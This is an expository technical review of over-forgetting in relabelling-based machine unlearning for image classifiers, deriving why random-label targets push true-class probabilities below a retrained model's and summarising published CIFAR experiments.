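# Over-forgetting in relabelling-based machine unlearning

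## Machine unlearning, the retrained model and relabelling

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had been left out. The direct method is to train a new model on the remaining data. Because this takes a lot of computation, researchers have looked for faster methods. One of the simplest is to relabel the unwanted examples with wrong labels, often random ones, and train the existing model a little further. Relabelling removes much of what the model learned from those examples, but it also tends to cause over-forgetting, which means that the model gets more of them wrong, or gives their correct labels a lower probability, than a model that was never trained on them.

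Much of the interest in unlearning comes from the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, but a company that erases a customer's photographs from its servers may still be running a classifier trained on them. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2021), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, conclude that deleting the stored data does not by itself protect the people in it. Neural networks memorise part of their training data, and an attacker who can query the model may be able to tell whether a given record was in that data. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, mention reasons for unlearning that are unrelated to privacy, such as faulty examples that lower a model's performance and biases introduced by one part of the data.

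### Retraining as the reference

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both sets, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the forget set never influenced the retrained model's weights, the field judges an unlearning method by how closely its model's behaviour matches that of the retrained model.

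Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning, which guarantees removal. SISA, an exact method that needs less computation, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, but the developer has to set this up before the first training run. Approximate unlearning starts from the original model as it is and needs far less computation than retraining, but it doesn't guarantee removal. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) trained their models for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data) and ran most unlearning methods for five, using about 5% of the computation. Retraining is practical for image classifiers of this size; He and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card. The computation required becomes an obstacle with large models, or when deletion requests keep arriving.

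Researchers retrain the model on small datasets to score the shortcuts against it, but anyone who needs a shortcut in practice has no retrained model to compare with.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Most work on relabelling concerns image classifiers. For an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

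$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the label $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss is 0.17 if the label is the first class and 3.17 if it is the third. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so changing an example's label changes which probability the next steps will raise. The true-class probability is the probability that a model gives to an example's original, correct label, and most of what follows concerns how far it falls.

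### What the retrained model does with deleted examples

A model that has forgotten an image can usually still classify it correctly. CIFAR-100, a standard test set for this work, has 100 classes with 500 training images each. Deleting a random 1% removes about five images per class, and a model trained on the other 495 bicycles can still recognise bicycles in general. In experiments by He and colleagues, the retrained model correctly classified 75.32% of the deleted images and 76.18% of ordinary test images. The two figures are close because randomly deleted images, like test images, are outside the retrained model's training data.

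Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, make the same point with aircraft. Suppose the training set has an aeroplane class and someone asks to delete the Boeings. The other aircraft remain in the training set, so a good unlearned model should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. If it classifies them as animals or mushrooms, it has learned to be wrong about Boeings in particular, which requires information about Boeings. An observer could then identify the deleted images from the model's strange answers. Chundawat and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, because the attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

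How much the retrained model gets right depends on what else of the same kind remains. Papers distinguish three scenarios. In random-subset deletion the forget set is a random sample of the whole training set. In full-class deletion it is every example with a given label. Sub-class deletion lies between them, and the usual testing ground is CIFAR-20, which consists of the CIFAR-100 images under 20 broader labels, each covering five of the original classes. The forget set is then one of the five, such as the rockets within a broader class of vehicles. These are He and colleagues' figures for the retrained model:

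| Scenario | Dataset | Deleted | Accuracy on deleted training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 92.80% | 93.26% |
| Random subset | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 75.32% | 76.18% |
| Random subset | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 74.76% | 75.68% |
| Random subset | TinyImageNet | 1% | 68.00% | 66.93% |
| Sub-class | CIFAR-20 | Sea | 80.08% | 84.66% |
| Sub-class | CIFAR-20 | "Vehicle2" | 45.72% | 84.95% |
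| Sub-class | CIFAR-20 | Rocket | 3.04% | 84.94% |
| Full class | CIFAR-100 | Rocket | 0.00% | 76.44% |

The sub-class rows are the most instructive. Sea pictures share their broader label with clouds, plains, mountains and forests, so a model that has learned those will presumably give a seascape the same label. Rockets share theirs with lawnmowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and learning those does little to help a model label a rocket. Chundawat and colleagues had found the same spread a year earlier. Their retrained ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, got 83% of the sea images right, 82% of the babies, 14% of the lamps and 3% of the rockets.

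In full-class deletion, the retrained model's forget accuracy is always zero, because no retain example has the deleted label and training never raises that output for any input. An unlearned model's accuracy cannot fall below zero, so forget accuracy cannot reveal over-forgetting in this scenario.

Real requests need not fit any of the three. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, point out that when a customer closes a shopping account, the records to be deleted are concentrated in a few categories. They deleted 30% of CIFAR-100 and varied how evenly the deletions were spread across classes. With an even spread, the retrained model classified 59.11% of the deleted images correctly, again close to its 59.74% on test images. When the number deleted from each class was proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is the rank of the class, it classified 19.30% correctly, and with $1/k^2$ it classified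 1.82% correctly. How much a model should forget therefore depends on the request.

### The relabelling methods

Random labels came into this literature as a baseline. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed scrubbing information from a network by adding noise to selected weights, and compared their method with others that needed less computation. One of these was to give the forget images random labels, leave the retain images unchanged, and fine-tune the original model (train it further). In these early results, the random labels removed too little. When the researchers deleted 100 images from their Lacuna-10 dataset, the retrained network misclassified 29.0% of them and the random-label network only 14.3%. When they deleted a whole class, the error rates were 100% and 90.3%. Evidently, wrong labels do not always cause over-forgetting, and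 the outcome depends heavily on how far the training goes.

Graves and colleagues turned relabelling into a method in its own right. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* presents it alongside a second method, "Amnesiac Unlearning", which reverses what the model learned from training batches that contained sensitive data. The paper calls the relabelling method simply "Unlearning", but later papers that compare their methods with "Amnesiac" usually mean this one. To remove a whole class, the data holder replaces each label in it with a randomly chosen incorrect one. To remove selected examples, the holder takes them out of the dataset and adds back a few copies of each, every copy with a random incorrect label. The model then trains for a small number of iterations on the modified dataset, in which the retain examples keep their true labels. The paper concedes a drawback, which is that the holder must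 keep the sensitive data until unlearning is finished, though the GDPR's one-month deadline leaves enough time.

Bad Teacher, which Chundawat and colleagues published in 2023, does away with hard labels. It uses three networks. The student begins as a copy of the original model and is the one that will do the forgetting. The competent teacher is the original model itself, frozen. The incompetent teacher is a network with random weights that has never learned anything. The student trains to match the competent teacher's probabilities on retain examples and the incompetent teacher's on forget examples, with the loss

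$$L(x, l) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_s(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_d(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the student, $T_s$ the competent teacher, $T_d$ the incompetent one, and $l$ is 1 for a forget example and 0 for a retain example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The label for a forget example is therefore a full vector of probabilities, which in practice are nearly equal. Training uses only a small subset of the retain set. The stated aim was to make the student's knowledge of the forget set random without driving its accuracy there to zero, so the risk of over-forgetting was already recognised.

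Fan and colleagues published SalUn (saliency unlearning) in 2024. It uses the same labels as Amnesiac, with a random incorrect class for each forget example and the true class for each retain example. It also uses the same loss, as He and colleagues describe it. SalUn adds a mask over the weights. It measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set, then trains only the weights with the largest effect (by default, half of all weights) and freezes the rest. Even with the mask, Yu and colleagues found true-class probabilities below the retrained model's.

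The figures that later papers report for these methods usually come from reimplementations, which can differ from the originals. For example, Graves and colleagues' Amnesiac inserted several differently labelled copies of each forget example, while the version by He and colleagues gives each one a single random label. He and colleagues also describe Bad Teacher as using the full retain set.

He and colleagues also say that the ideal label for a forget example would be the retrained model's prediction. Getting that prediction requires retraining, which unlearning is meant to avoid, so every rule above is a substitute for it.

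### Over-forgetting and under-forgetting

The most exact definition comes from Yu and colleagues. Take a forget example $x_i$ with correct class $c$. Write $p_{\theta_u}(c \mid x_i)$ for its true-class probability under the unlearned model, $p_{\theta_*}(c \mid x_i)$ for the same quantity under the retrained model, and $\tau_i$ for a small positive tolerance. Then the outcome for that example is

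- under-forgetting, if $p_{\theta_u}(c \mid x_i) > p_{\theta_*}(c \mid x_i) + \tau_i$;
- faithful forgetting, if $|p_{\theta_u}(c \mid x_i) - p_{\theta_*}(c \mid x_i)| \le \tau_i$;
- over-forgetting, if $p_{\theta_u}(c \mid x_i) < p_{\theta_*}(c \mid x_i) - \tau_i$.

Some tolerance is unavoidable because retraining twice from different random starting weights gives slightly different models. In He and colleagues' five runs on CIFAR-100 with 1% of the data deleted, the retrained model's forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The definition does not fix the tolerance $\tau_i$, so a count of over-forgotten examples means little without the value used.

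He and colleagues define over-forgetting by accuracy on the whole forget set, so a model over-forgets when it classifies clearly fewer forget examples correctly than the retrained model does. This definition and Yu and colleagues' can give different results. Suppose the retrained model gives an image of a cat a true-class probability of 0.80 and the unlearned model gives it 0.45, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes. Both models classify the image as a cat, so accuracy is unchanged, but by Yu and colleagues' definition, with any sensible tolerance, the unlearned model has over-forgotten the image.

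"Over-unlearning" often means damage to the data that the model was supposed to keep, and in work on large language models "over-forgetting" can mean this too. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-forgetting" for the harm that unlearning does to a model's performance on other, non-targeted tasks. This is a different failure from over-forgetting as this report uses the term, and a model can suffer from either without the other. "Collateral forgetting" is a clearer name for damage to examples outside the forget set that retraining would not have caused.

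### The metrics and their conventions

Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that a model still assigns to the original labels:

$$\mathrm{FA} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_f} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $f(x_i)$ the model's prediction. Retain accuracy and test accuracy are the same share computed on the retain set and on held-out test images. Cadet and colleagues define them so, as do Yu and colleagues. He and colleagues, however, report accuracy on *test* data under the heading "retain accuracy", which is why their figure for a retrained CIFAR-100 model is about 76% while Yu and colleagues' is nearly 100%.

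A membership-inference attack uses a model's output to infer whether an example was in the model's training data. He and colleagues' version uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one class and high when it spreads it across many. They train a simple classifier to separate retain examples (members) from test examples (non-members) by entropy, apply it to the forget set, and report the percentage it classes as members. The paper on MUSO, another relabelling method, uses the same convention. Under this convention a lower figure suggests more forgetting, but the goal is not zero. Even for the retrained model, the attack classes 55.24% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images as members, because the model is confident about many images that were never in its training data.

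In Yu and colleagues' tables, a higher membership inference score means more forgetting. For the retrained model, the score is almost exactly 100 minus the forget accuracy. With evenly spread deletion the score is 40.89 and the accuracy is 59.11, and in the $1/k$ case they are 80.70 and 19.30. The score therefore appears to be the share of examples classified as non-members, and for the retrained model it adds almost no information beyond the accuracy. Cadet and colleagues use another scale, indiscernibility, which reaches 1 when the attack does no better than guessing.

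Some early metrics reward over-forgetting. Chundawat and colleagues wrote that attack probabilities on the forget set should be lower after unlearning. For deleted sea images, their ResNet18 student scored 0.42 and the retrained model 0.88. By that rule the student's lower score is better, even though it is 0.46 away from the retrained model's. They also proposed zero retrain forgetting (ZRF), a score that can be computed without a retrained model. It compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set with those of a randomly initialised network, and a score of 1 means that the two match. But the best score is the one a retrained model would get, which for ResNet18 was between 0.87 and 0.94 depending on the sub-class. As a substitute for the retrained model's score, they suggest the unlearned model's score on test data.

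Most papers rank methods by the average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model over several metrics. For random subsets, He and colleagues average three metrics: test accuracy, forget accuracy and membership rate. With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, plain fine-tuning on the retain set differs from the retrained model by 0.11, 10.96 and 11.00 points on these, for an average gap of 7.36. Yu and colleagues average four metrics, but two of them, forget accuracy and membership inference, nearly mirror each other, so a difference in forget accuracy can count double. In one of their Tiny-ImageNet runs, fine-tuning is off by 61.33 points on both. Taking absolute values also hides the direction of the difference. In He and colleagues' test, fine-tuning under-forgets, with a forget accuracy of 86.28% against the retrained model's 75.32%, but a method that fell equally far below the retrained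 model would have received the same score.

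## What random labels ask the model to predict

Each way of relabelling has one prediction at which training on the new labels stops changing the model. If the retrained model predicts something else, further training will still change an unlearned model that matches it, making the match worse.

### The gradient on a relabelled example

Take a forget example with correct class $c$, and suppose the developer gives it the wrong label $c'$. Written out in logits, its cross-entropy loss is

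$$L = -\log p_{c'} = -z_{c'} + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to a logit $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the softmax probability $p_j$. The first term adds $-1$ for the assigned class and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore $p_{c'} - 1$ for the assigned class's logit and $p_j$ for every other logit, including $p_c$ for the true class's. Yu and colleagues derive the expressions for the true and assigned classes in an appendix. Gradient descent lowers the true class's logit in proportion to $p_c$ and raises the assigned class's logit in proportion to $1 - p_{c'}$. For example, if the logits are 3, 1 and 0, the true class is the first and the assigned class is the third, then the gradients are 0.84, 0.11 and −0.96.

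The push on the true class is strongest at the start. For an image that the model has learned well, with $p_c = 0.99$, the gradient on the true logit is −0.01 under the correct label and 0.99 after relabelling. The gradient then shrinks as $p_c$ falls, but it stays positive.

The true-class probability can rise even as the true logit falls, because the other logits change too. A small step of size $\eta$ on the logits changes $\log p_c$ by about $-\eta\,(p_c + p_{c'} - \sum_j p_j^2)$. The sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability, so whenever $c$ is the model's top class, the expression in parentheses is positive and $p_c$ falls. This is true of most forget examples at the start, since the original model was trained on their correct labels.

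### The target of each rule

When an example's label changes during training, the average gradient determines what the model learns to predict. If a rule gives the example label $j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected gradient on $z_j$ is $p_j - q_j$. This is zero for every class only when the model's prediction equals $q$, so $q$ is the rule's target. The same formula covers soft labels, where $q$ is the label itself.

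**A fixed wrong label** puts all the target probability on one wrong class. Softmax never reaches exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the prediction towards that class, but more weakly as it gets closer. He and colleagues tested a version of Amnesiac that uses this rule, and they describe its end state as a confident prediction of the newly assigned class. To reach that state, the network must memorise a separate label for each image. If it cannot tell two forget images apart, it has to give both the same prediction, and it minimises the loss by splitting the probability between their two labels. Over many similar images, fixed labels then act much like labels that change.

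**A wrong label redrawn each epoch** gives an average target of zero on the true class and $1/(K-1)$ on each of the others. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* approximates this target by using several differently labelled copies. *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (Li and Ghosh, 2023) produces it exactly, by training on the deleted example with all $K-1$ wrong labels in a single batch. The target of zero is below the $1/K$ that a model with no knowledge of the image would give every class, and a model needs information about which class is correct to stay reliably below $1/K$ on that class.

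A run can end before the model reaches its target. Li and Ghosh deleted 600 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their model still classified 97.67% of them correctly, compared with 99.00% for a retrained model. At the target it would have classified none correctly, so one batch per deletion had moved it only a small part of the way.

**A label redrawn from all classes**, including the correct one, gives every class a target of $1/K$. Cadet and colleagues use this rule under the name "Successive Random Labels". Papers define random labelling differently. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) draws from the other classes only, while *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) draws from all of them. If the developer draws only once from all the classes, about one forget example in $K$ keeps its correct label, and the model continues training towards that label. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*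 (2025) describes random-label methods as aiming at random guessing, which is accurate only if the draw includes the correct class.

The difference is largest with two classes, where excluding the correct label leaves only one possible label and gives a target of 0, while an unrestricted draw gives a target of 1/2. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse the unrestricted case for logistic regression, a linear model that turns a single logit into a probability. They draw a fresh label for each forget example at every step, which on average is equivalent to training on a soft label of 1/2. They prove that if training continues to convergence, the expected logit goes to zero, whatever the retrained model would have predicted.

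Adding retain examples with their true labels does not change the target on the forget examples. When the model has enough features to fit every label, Dolgova and Stich's formula for the combined solution still gives each forget example a logit of zero. The proof does not cover deep networks, though they can also often fit nearly all of their training data.

**A randomly initialised teacher**, as in Bad Teacher, supplies its output as the target. On a forget example, the gradient on the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, so it is zero when the two match. The teacher's output is only approximately uniform, although He and colleagues treat it as uniform. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) makes its labels by averaging the outputs of several untrained networks, and adds a correction because the average can be biased on particular data. The target also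 depends on the teacher's random starting weights, so *RULER* (2026) repeated its test of Bad Teacher with two more random seeds.

| Rule | Target for the true class | Target for the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrong label | 0 | 1 on the assigned class, 0 on the rest |
| Wrong label redrawn each epoch | 0 | $1/(K-1)$ each |
| Label redrawn from all classes | $1/K$ | $1/K$ each |
| Randomly initialised teacher | about $1/K$ | about $1/K$ each |

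### Why training crosses the retrained model's probability

Whether these targets cause over-forgetting depends on where the model starts. Yu and colleagues show that, for a single deleted example, the original model's true-class probability is at least as high as the retrained model's. Let $\mathcal{L}_*(\theta)$ be the total loss on the data without the example, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss on the example itself. The original model $\theta_o$ minimises $\mathcal{L}_* + \ell_i$, so

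$$\mathcal{L}_*(\theta_o) + \ell_i(\theta_o) \le \mathcal{L}_*(\theta_*) + \ell_i(\theta_*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ell_i(\theta_o) - \ell_i(\theta_*) \le \mathcal{L}_*(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}_*(\theta_o) \le 0$$

The last step holds because the retrained model $\theta_*$ minimises $\mathcal{L}_*$. The original model's loss on the example is therefore no higher than the retrained model's. Since the loss is $-\log p_c$, the original model gives the true class at least as high a probability as the retrained model does.

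The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which training a deep network does not guarantee. With a larger forget set, the same steps prove only that the original model's total loss on the set is no higher than the retrained model's, so individual examples can be exceptions. In practice, the original model's loss on the deleted images is usually much lower, because it trained on them and networks like Yu and colleagues' classify nearly all of their training images correctly.

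For a given example, $p^*$ is the retrained model's true-class probability and $q_c$ is the target probability for that class. The model being unlearned starts at or above $p^*$. If $q_c$ is below $p^*$, any run that gets close enough to the target must first pass $p^*$. When the model reaches $p^*$, the expected gradient on the true logit is $p^* - q_c$, which is still positive, and nothing in the forget loss indicates that training should stop there. With $p^* = 0.75$ and a uniform target over ten classes, this gradient is 0.65.

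Yu and colleagues also state in a proposition that a method with access only to the forget set is "prone to severe over-forgetting". Their proof combines the gradient above with the observation that a retrained model would still recognise the class from other examples. This establishes the direction of the push and the lack of a natural stopping point, but it does not prove that a given run overshoots. Whether it does depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and, when the training data includes the retain set, the retain examples of the same class, which can push the shared weights the other way. Golatkar and colleagues' random-label network stopped before it reached the retrained error rate, but in He and colleagues' accuracy curves, the relabelling methods all pass the retrained model's accuracy.

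### When the target is below the retrained prediction

For a uniform target, the crossing argument requires $p^* > 1/K$, a threshold of only 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred. The largest of $K$ probabilities is never below $1/K$, so every deleted image that the retrained model classifies correctly meets the condition, leaving aside exact ties. In He and colleagues' test with 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, the retrained model classified about three quarters of the forget set correctly. Some misclassified images will meet the condition too.

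When the forget set is chosen at random, a retrained classifier that does well on test images will, on average, give the deleted images a true-class probability well above $1/K$. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove that the retrained model's expected loss on such a forget set equals its expected loss on new data from the same source. The proof assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the deleted ones are equivalent to new data for a model that never trained on them. The same equality holds for accuracy and any other bounded statistic of the predictions, including the true-class probability.

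The theorem does not cover forget sets chosen by content. In He and colleagues' sub-class test, the retrained model misclassified nearly all of the deleted rockets. For most of these errors, accuracy alone does not show whether $p^*$ is above or below 0.05, the uniform target for 20 classes.

The argument mostly does not apply to full-class deletion. Every retain example contributes a gradient of $p_c$ on the deleted class's logit, so retraining pushes that logit down throughout. The retrained model's true-class probability on the deleted images is therefore close to zero. A uniform target is higher than this, so a model that approaches it from above will under-forget.

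The Bad Teacher results from He and colleagues fit this. When they deleted whole CIFAR-100 classes, the student still classified 5.60% of the deleted rocket images and 15.76% of the sea images correctly, while the retrained model, Amnesiac and SalUn all scored zero. They attribute Bad Teacher's under-forgetting to predictions that remain between the original confident answer and a uniform one, with the old class still ranked highest. Extending training from five epochs to 20 barely changed the sea figure, at 15.12%, and raised the rocket figure to 17.76%.

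With wrong labels, the target for the true class is zero on deleted images, so the true-class probability can overshoot by at most $p^*$, which is tiny. The probabilities of the other classes can still be wrong. Given a seascape, a model retrained without the sea class will presumably favour similar classes such as plains or clouds, whereas random wrong labels favour no class. In He and colleagues' test, the membership attack classed 26.84% of the deleted sea images as members for the retrained model and 5.00% for Amnesiac, so the two models' outputs differed even though both had a forget accuracy of zero. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyses how a retrained model behaves on images of a deleted class and uses the result to build a stronger membership attack, which reveals weaknesses in existing unlearning methods.

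### A ten-class example

The target mismatch is the difference between the label a developer imposes and the retrained model's prediction. Suppose there are ten classes, and the retrained model gives a deleted image a probability of 0.75 for its true class, 0.15 for a similar-looking class (such as "dog" for a picture of a cat), and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. The original model, which was trained on the image, gives 0.99 to the true class and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine.

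The KL divergence from the retrained prediction $P$ to another prediction $Q$ is $\sum_j P_j \ln(P_j/Q_j)$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the original model it is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.99} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.00111} + 8 \times 0.0125\ln\frac{0.0125}{0.00111} \approx 0.77$$

For the uniform target it is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.1} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} + 8 \times 0.0125\ln\frac{0.0125}{0.1} \approx 1.36$$

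By this measure, the target is further from the retrained model than the original model is, so a developer who left the original model unchanged would end up closer to the retrained model than one who trained all the way to the target.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the first version heavily penalises any $Q$ that gives almost no probability to a class that is plausible under $P$. If the original model had given the true class 0.9999, its divergence would have been 1.91, higher than the uniform target's. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ makes the comparison less sensitive to the original model's confidence. The original model is then 0.25 nats from the retrained prediction, or 0.29 if it gives the true class 0.9999, and the uniform target is 1.42 nats away. The table gives both versions for the original model, for the point where the true-class probability passes 0.75, and for the targets.

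| Prediction or target | True class | Lookalike | Each of the other eight | KL from retrained prediction | KL to retrained prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 |
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| At the crossing | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Uniform target | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Wrong labels, redrawn | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | infinite | 1.91 |
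| One fixed wrong label | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | infinite | 4.11 on average |

The crossing row assumes that training on the uniform target acts only on this image's logits. The nine wrong classes start with equal probabilities and receive equal updates, so they stay equal while the true class falls from 0.99 towards 0.10. The first KL divergence drops from 0.77 to 0.17 when the true-class probability reaches 0.75, then climbs towards 1.36. Early training therefore brings the model closer to the retrained one. But even if training stops at the best moment, 0.17 nats remain, because random labels contain no information about the lookalike and so cannot recover the 0.15 probability that the retrained model gives it.

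### Measured mismatch

He and colleagues measured the mismatch on several real datasets. For each method, they computed the KL divergence between the labels it assigned and the retrained model's predictions on the same inputs, averaged over the inputs the method uses for forgetting. They then plotted this average against the gap in forget accuracy between the method and the retrained model. Their own method, NatMU, blends each forget image with retain images and labels the blends with the retain images' classes. It had a much smaller divergence than Amnesiac and Bad Teacher, and a smaller accuracy gap.

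This agrees with the ten-class example, but it is limited evidence that the labels cause the gap. The comparison covers only three methods, and NatMU changes the images as well as the labels, so its divergence is for blended images while Amnesiac's is for the original ones. The labels also don't determine where forgetting stops. In the tuned runs with 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, Amnesiac still used random labels but finished 0.36 points from the retrained model's forget accuracy, compared with 0.24 points for NatMU.

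## Why training runs past the retrained model

Amnesiac's 0.36-point gap on CIFAR-100 came from a five-epoch run, at a learning rate that He and colleagues picked by comparing forget accuracy with the retrained model's. When they trained for 20 epochs with the other settings unchanged, Amnesiac's forget accuracy fell to zero.

### Forget accuracy over a longer run

The experiment uses a ResNet18 and deletes a random 1% of CIFAR-100 (500 images). Forget accuracy starts near 100%, because the original model trained on these images with their correct labels. Under Amnesiac, Bad Teacher and SalUn, it falls past the retrained model's 75.32% and keeps falling. Under NatMU, it levels off near that figure. He and colleagues mark on their plot the point partway through training at which a developer would have to stop each of the other methods. In the abstract of the paper's 2025 journal version, He,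 Li and Cheng still attribute over-forgetting to the incorrect labels.

Without a retrained model to compare against, a developer may well train for longer to be sure that the data is gone. To imitate this, He and colleagues extended the runs from 5 epochs to 20 and changed nothing else. The table gives forget accuracy in percent after 5 and 20 epochs.

| Deleted | Retrained | Amnesiac | Bad Teacher | SalUn | NatMU |
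|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 92.80 | 92.52 → 11.04 | 91.60 → 31.40 | 93.00 → 25.36 | 93.08 → 91.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 93.64 | 93.56 → 0.07 | 93.44 → 10.79 | 93.15 → 0.08 | 93.88 → 92.42 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 75.32 | 75.68 → 0.00 | 74.20 → 50.16 | 74.60 → 0.36 | 75.08 → 71.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 74.76 | 74.59 → 0.01 | 74.42 → 63.74 | 75.14 → 0.01 | 74.50 → 68.35 |
| CIFAR-20, sea | 80.08 | 80.88 → 0.00 | 80.88 → 14.00 | 82.08 → 13.84 | 81.40 → 79.60 |

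Random guessing would get about five of the 500 CIFAR-100 images right, and Amnesiac got none. Bad Teacher's accuracy falls more slowly on CIFAR-100, where the correct class often still ranks first after 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data deleted, its accuracy ends at 10.79%, about the same as random guessing. NatMU also finishes 6.41 points below the retrained model on CIFAR-100 with 10% deleted, and about nine points away from it on TinyImageNet.

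The five-epoch runs differ from the first five epochs of the 20-epoch runs because He and colleagues used a cosine schedule for the relabelling methods, which lowers the learning rate towards zero over each run. In a short run, the model therefore settles as the steps become tiny, even if it is still far from its target, and the choice of learning rate determines where it settles.

According to the paper's introduction, NatMU narrows the forget-accuracy gap on the CIFAR-20 sub-class "Vehicle2" from 39.44 points to 1.72. The 39.44-point gap is the result of training Bad Teacher for too long. After 20 epochs, it classified 6.28% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 45.72% for the retrained model. Amnesiac and SalUn did worse in the same test, with gaps of 45.72 and 45.64 points. After five tuned epochs, the gaps were only 7.84 points for Bad Teacher, 2.88 for Amnesiac and 1.08 for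 SalUn. Bad Teacher was still under-forgetting at that point, with 53.56% accuracy on the deleted images.

### Why the retain examples do not stop it

Amnesiac and SalUn train on the retain set with its correct labels at the same time as the relabelled images, and one might expect those correct labels to hold the model back. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the combined loss as

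$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(f_\theta(x), \tilde{y}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set, $\tilde{y}$ is a random incorrect label, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. The two terms compete only if the network cannot make both small. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and 500 arbitrary labels use up little of that capacity.

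*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that when a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, its training loss has many minimisers, and the original model minimises the loss on both the full training set and the retain set. A low retain loss therefore cannot distinguish the original model from the retrained one, or either of them from a model that has memorised a wrong label for every forget image, because that model can fit the retain set too. The model with the memorised labels has the lowest forget loss of the three, so training moves towards that model.

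The gradients lead to the same conclusion. A retain example that the model already classifies with confidence produces almost no gradient on its logits. The gradient becomes noticeable only after an update on the forget images has damaged the prediction for that example, and it then repairs the prediction. Retain images of the same class do limit the forgetting somewhat, because an update that lowers the bicycle score of a deleted bicycle image also lowers it for similar images in the retain set. But the network can fit both the new label and the retain labels by memorising details peculiar to the deleted image.

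Accuracy on the other data barely changes when a model over-forgets, so it gives developers little warning. In He and colleagues' test with 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, Amnesiac's test accuracy was 76.17% after 5 epochs and 76.08% after 20, while its forget accuracy fell from 75.68% to zero. The retrained model's test accuracy was 76.18%. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), with 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, the plain random-label baseline misclassified 7.61% of the forget set, compared with 5.24% for the retrained model, but still classified 99.67% of the retain set correctly.

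A network can learn only so many wrong labels before it loses test accuracy. With 10% of CIFAR-100 deleted, test accuracy after 20 epochs was 4.47 points below the retrained model's for Amnesiac and 9.19 points below for SalUn. By then, forget accuracy had already reached 0.01% for both methods.

### Evidence that the model memorises the wrong labels

In the sub-class runs, He and colleagues measured accuracy on both the deleted training images and test images of the same sub-class, though they do not dwell on the comparison. The retrained model never trained on either set and scored similarly on both, with 80.08% on the deleted sea images and 83.60% on the test images. After 20 epochs, Amnesiac scored 0.00% on the deleted sea images and 23.60% on the test images. This gap means that the model had learned something about the particular images it was supposed to forget, since merely losing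 the ability to recognise seascapes would have left the two figures about equal.

In full-class deletion, forget accuracy is zero throughout, but the membership rate changes with further training. Amnesiac's membership rate on deleted rockets rose from 8.68% after 5 epochs to 79.16% after 20, compared with 14.64% for the retrained model. He et al. attribute the increase to the model's growing confidence in the reassigned labels.

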